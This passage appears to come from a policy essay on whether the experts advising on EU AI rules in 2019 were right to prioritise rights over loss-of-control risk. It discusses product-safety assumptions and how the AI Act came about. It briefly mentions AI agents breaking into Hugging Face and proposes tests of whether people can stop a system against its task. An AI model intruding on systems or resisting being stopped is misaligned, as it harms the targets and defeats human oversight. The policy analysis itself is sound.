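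Product safety methods matter mainly for the AI Act, because lawmakers modelled its checks on rules for products such as machinery and toys. Those rules work well for something with a known purpose, a maker and a date of sale. An inspector can test a toy before it is sold and expect it to be the same a year later. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that AI agents do not fit these assumptions, because they act in situations nobody foresaw and may change their behaviour over time. The product safety approach also explains why the law is weakest on models that have not left the company developing them, since ordinary products do little harm before they leave the factory.

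These explanations make deliberate displacement less likely. Officials who used existing laws and methods, and left out what they could not agree on, would have produced much the same texts without wanting to hide anything. Displacement could still have occurred unintentionally.

### Whether a focus on rights was right for 2019

The case for the experts' choice is strong. In 2019, software was already influencing bail, credit and welfare decisions, and the people affected had few ways to challenge it. AI systems were far from able to escape anyone's control, and even in 2025 Claude could not run a vending machine at a profit. A legal duty to prevent loss of control would have had no tests or standards behind it in 2019, and it would have been unclear who had to comply. Companies might have met it with paperwork, and officials would have had less time for people wrongly denied benefits by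 software.

The experts might also have regulated the wrong thing. Their draft listed AI with subjective experience and AI that makes its own moral judgments alongside AI that improves itself, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did not need subjective experience or moral judgments of their own to do so.

The reply is that protecting rights did not require dropping the subject of losing control. The draft already contained a short explanation of how people might lose control of a self-improving system, and keeping it would not have reduced a loan applicant's protection. The experts could also have asked for modest measures that did not depend on a forecast, such as regular tests of whether people can stop a system when stopping conflicts with its task. Such tests would have been useful for ordinary software too.

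The timing of events supports the reply. About a year passed between the first vending machine experiment and the break-in at Hugging Face, while the AI Act took more than three years to get from proposal to adoption. Lawmakers added its rules on general-purpose models late, which Gardhouse and colleagues consider one reason the rules are so unspecific. If AI abilities can change that much faster than law, officials have to start work on a danger while it still looks remote.

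The experts were probably right to put rights first in 2019, and wrong to let the explanation of the longer-term danger disappear. It is much less certain that keeping it would have changed the AI Act, because the Commission might have ignored a contested paragraph in 2021 as it ignored a contested footnote.
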